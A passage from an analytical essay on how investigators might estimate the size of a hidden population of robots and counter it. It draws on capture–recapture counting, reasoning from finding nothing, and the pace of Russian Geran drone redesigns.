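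Many chips also have a date code. The drone that hit Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026 contained a chip made in November 2025, so somebody must have assembled the drone between those dates. Date codes help investigators work out whether the owner built all the machines at once or is still building, though not how many machines there are. If specimens found over ten years all contain chips from the same few months, there was probably one production run, unless the owner stockpiled chips. Scraping off the codes, like scraping off part numbers, would slow investigators down but might not stop them.

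### Estimating numbers from repeated sightings

Investigators may see machines without recovering any. Ecologists face a similar problem with animals that are hard to catch, and often use capture–recapture to estimate their numbers. *Mark-Recapture and Mark-Resight Methods for Estimating Abundance with Remote Cameras* explains that they don't have to touch the animals if they can recognise individuals in photographs by their coats. Investigators might recognise a machine by a scratch, a repaired wing or a slightly rough motor.

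Suppose cameras around a city photograph 12 different machines in March and 15 in April, and 4 of the April machines had also appeared in March. The March machines make up 4/15 of the April sample. If that sample is typical, they make up 4/15 of the whole population too, so

12 / N = 4 / 15, and N = 12 × 15 / 4 = 45.

A standard correction for small samples reduces this to 13 × 16 / 5 − 1, or about 41.

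The estimate is sensitive to mistakes. If observers fail to recognise one of the four returning machines, the simple estimate rises from 45 to 60. *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation* describes this kind of error. With mass-produced robots, the opposite mistake seems more likely. If observers wrongly match two new machines to ones they have already seen, they count six repeats and the estimate falls to 30. The estimate will also be too low if some machines fly past the cameras every day while others sit in a conduit and never appear.

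Decoys make counting even harder. Russia sends cheap imitation drones along with its Shaheds. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimates that about a third of recorded launches were real Shahed-136s, but calls that number "extremely uncertain".

Capture–recapture would not have worked for the European sightings of 2025, because nobody could tell whether two lights in the sky were the same object. The method requires people to see the machines clearly and repeatedly, so it is little use for counting well-hidden ones.

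### What finding nothing implies

Investigators can put an upper limit on the size of a hidden population even without specimens or clear sightings, provided they know how often the machines fail and how often people find the failed ones.

By the same reasoning as in the first-recovery formula, if people recover *R* machines a year on average, the chance of no recovery in *T* years is exp(−*RT*). This falls to 5% when *RT* is −ln(0.05), or about 3. After *T* years without a recovery, the 95% upper bound on *R* is therefore about 3/*T*. For 20 years it is 0.15 recoveries a year. If 5% of machines are lost each year and 1% of those are recovered, then

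N ≤ 0.15 / (0.05 × 0.01) = 300.

In other words, if there were 300 or more machines, there would have been at least a 95% chance of recovering one by now.

The bound depends entirely on the assumed rates:

| Recovery fraction | Upper bound if 5% are lost a year | Upper bound if 50% are lost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.004% | 75,000 | 7,500 |

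With both rates unknown, the answer after 20 years without a recovery might be anywhere from 30 machines to 75,000. A single recovery doesn't narrow the range much. At the rates in the first example, one recovery in 20 years would be compatible with about 5 to 470 machines. "No recovery" must also mean that nobody has recovered a machine, including governments that would keep it secret.

Snake hunters have faced the same uncertainty. In September 2014 a team went to Rota, a Pacific island with no known population of brown treesnakes, because a trap near the seaport had caught one. The snake could have been a lone stowaway from Guam or one of many. The team searched about 640 kilometres at night and found no population. In *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018) calculated that the searchers would have had a 99%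 chance of finding at least one snake if there had been one for every four hectares, but only a 17% chance if there had been one per square kilometre.

Both figures assume that a standard night's search has a 3.5% chance of finding any given snake. If that chance is 1%, the 99% figure falls to 73%. The researchers started from a detection rate of 7%, which came from a fenced plot on Guam with 117 known snakes, and halved it because snakes on a new island would probably be better fed and less active.

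Investigators could estimate what fraction of hidden robots gets found by scattering 1,000 realistic dummies and counting how many people hand in. If ten came back, the recovery fraction for similar machines would be about 1%. The estimate would be much more reliable after the first capture, because until then investigators would have to guess what the real machines looked like.

What people should conclude from finding nothing also depends on what they believed beforehand. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, give the formula that conservation managers use when they stop finding a pest. If *p* is the initial probability that none exist and *s* is the chance that the search would have found one if they did, the new probability that none exist is

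p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

Suppose somebody thinks a particular owner is equally likely to have 1,000 hidden machines or none. If 5% of the machines would be lost each year and others would recover 1% of those, 20 years without a recovery would raise the probability that the owner has none from 50% to over 99.99%. If others would recover only 0.004% of lost machines, the probability would rise only to 51%. The absence of recovered machines is therefore little evidence against an owner who can prevent nearly all recoveries.

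### Analysis time and version lifetime

An owner whose machines are captured can try to change the others before investigators use what they learn. Ukrainian researchers described this kind of race to The Kyiv Independent in October 2026, saying that a countermeasure takes four to six months and a new Russian modification takes two or three.

Suppose a version stays in use for *L* months, and investigators need *A* months from its first appearance to find a specimen and produce a countermeasure. The countermeasure is useful for *L* − *A* months, or not at all if *A* is greater than *L*. Even in the best case for the Ukrainians, *A* is four months and *L* is three, so the countermeasure is ready a month after the version goes out of use.

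This assumes that investigators start from nothing each time. If a fraction *s* of their earlier work still applies to the new version, they need only *A*(1 − *s*) months. With *A* at 5 and *L* at 2.5, they finish within the version's life if *s* exceeds 50%. If 70% of the work carries over, they need 1.5 months, and the countermeasure works for the last 40% of the version's life. The Ukrainians have been dismantling Gerans for years, so their four to six months presumably includes some of this benefit already. The calculation therefore better fits investigators facing a new family of machines.

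How much carries over depends on which parts the owner changes. CSIS gives enough dates to compare three parts of the Geran:

| Part | Changes | Time before the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese satellite antenna | Eight elements in a circle by January 2025, 16 in two rings by March, 16 in a square about three months later | 2–3 months |
| Mobile-network modem | Taped on in November 2023, a standard module by early 2025 | Just over a year |
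| Airframe | Iranian design from 2022, with new shapes in 2026 | More than 3 years |

A jamming technique aimed at one antenna could be out of date within a season, but a camera system trained to recognise the drone's outline could have kept working for years.

Investigators may also understand a part long before they need to. They learned from the intact Geran-3 they obtained in 2025 that Russia was trying out jet engines and mesh radios, but not whether or when these would appear in large numbers. Since summer 2026, jet-powered drones have attacked Kyiv daily. The researchers called the time before an effective response arrives a "window of opportunity" for Russia.

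By then Russia was abandoning the Geran-3. Ukrainian military intelligence says that production has ended and that Russia now makes about 3,000 of the newer Geran-4 and Geran-5 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says*. But both newer models have jet engines from the same Chinese manufacturer and share many other systems with the older drones. Much of what the researchers had learned from the captured Geran-3 therefore remained useful, even though the model was out of date.

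### Whether a hidden population can change as fast

Russia can change its drones quickly partly because each one flies only once. The old versions are used up, and the next shipment contains the new one. On 15 October 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran whose satellite receiver had been installed only a week earlier.

If an owner of long-lasting hidden machines loses 5% of them each year and replaces only those, half of the original machines will still be in the field after about 14 years. Investigators who need five months to learn from a captured machine will have plenty of time.

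The owner could also replace working machines. Replacing 1,000 machines every three months would mean delivering 4,000 new ones a year and either abandoning or collecting 4,000 old ones. If the owner abandoned them and people recovered 1%, investigators would receive about 40 specimens a year instead of one every two years. Collecting them avoids this, but somebody might notice each exchange. The yearly risk from exchanges alone would stay below 0.26%, the limit for indefinite concealment, only if the chance of discovery in each exchange were below about one in 1.5 million.

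Replacing each machine every five years is more realistic because it requires only 200 replacements a year. But if investigators recover a new version early and need five months to counter it, they have a working countermeasure for about 92% of the version's life. An owner can't match Russia's speed and still keep the machines hidden.

Frequent redesigns also need a busy factory. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* describes reports of Chinese components and machine tools supplied to the Russian plant, and of up to 12,000 workers from North Korea. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* uses export data to investigate the plant's suppliers. Russia can tolerate this attention because it is already known to make drones. An owner trying to stay secret could hide one small order of common parts much more easily than a new order every three months.

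#### Updates by radio

Changing the software is easier, because the owner can broadcast an update and the machines only have to receive it. Sending a 5-megabyte neural network at 1,000 bits a second takes about 11 hours. If the receiver draws 10 milliwatts, that uses 400 joules, or most of the energy in a one-gram battery. A faster link would save energy but usually needs a stronger or closer transmitter, which people are more likely to notice.

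A captured machine that still works and has its keys will also receive the new version, and investigators may be able to read it the same way they read the old one. The owner can prevent this by encrypting each update with a fresh key and sending that key separately to every machine except the captured one. For 1,000 machines with 256-bit keys, this adds only about four minutes to the broadcast. But the owner has to know which machine was captured, which is the same problem as when a robot requests its key by radio.

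Software updates can't change the machines' bodies, sensors or motor sounds. Investigators who learn to detect the machines by these features can still do so after any update.

#### Many versions at once

Instead of changing the machines over time, the owner could make them different from the start. Suppose there are *V* equally common versions with nothing in common. After *k* recoveries, investigators will on average have seen a share of

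1 − (1 − 1/V)^k

of them. With ten recoveries, which is what the illustrative rates give for 1,000 machines over 20 years, they will have seen 65% of 10 versions but under 10% of 100 versions.

A hundred unrelated versions would protect the population quite well, but the owner would have to design a new robot for every ten machines. If each version needed a $10 million custom chip, that would add $1 million to the cost of every machine. An owner on a budget would therefore probably vary the software and keep the hardware the same. Varying the software may give only limited protection, because a compiler can produce a thousand different-looking copies of one program that all choose targets in the same way. Investigators who understood one copy would still have to recognise the others, but they would already know what those machines were built to do.
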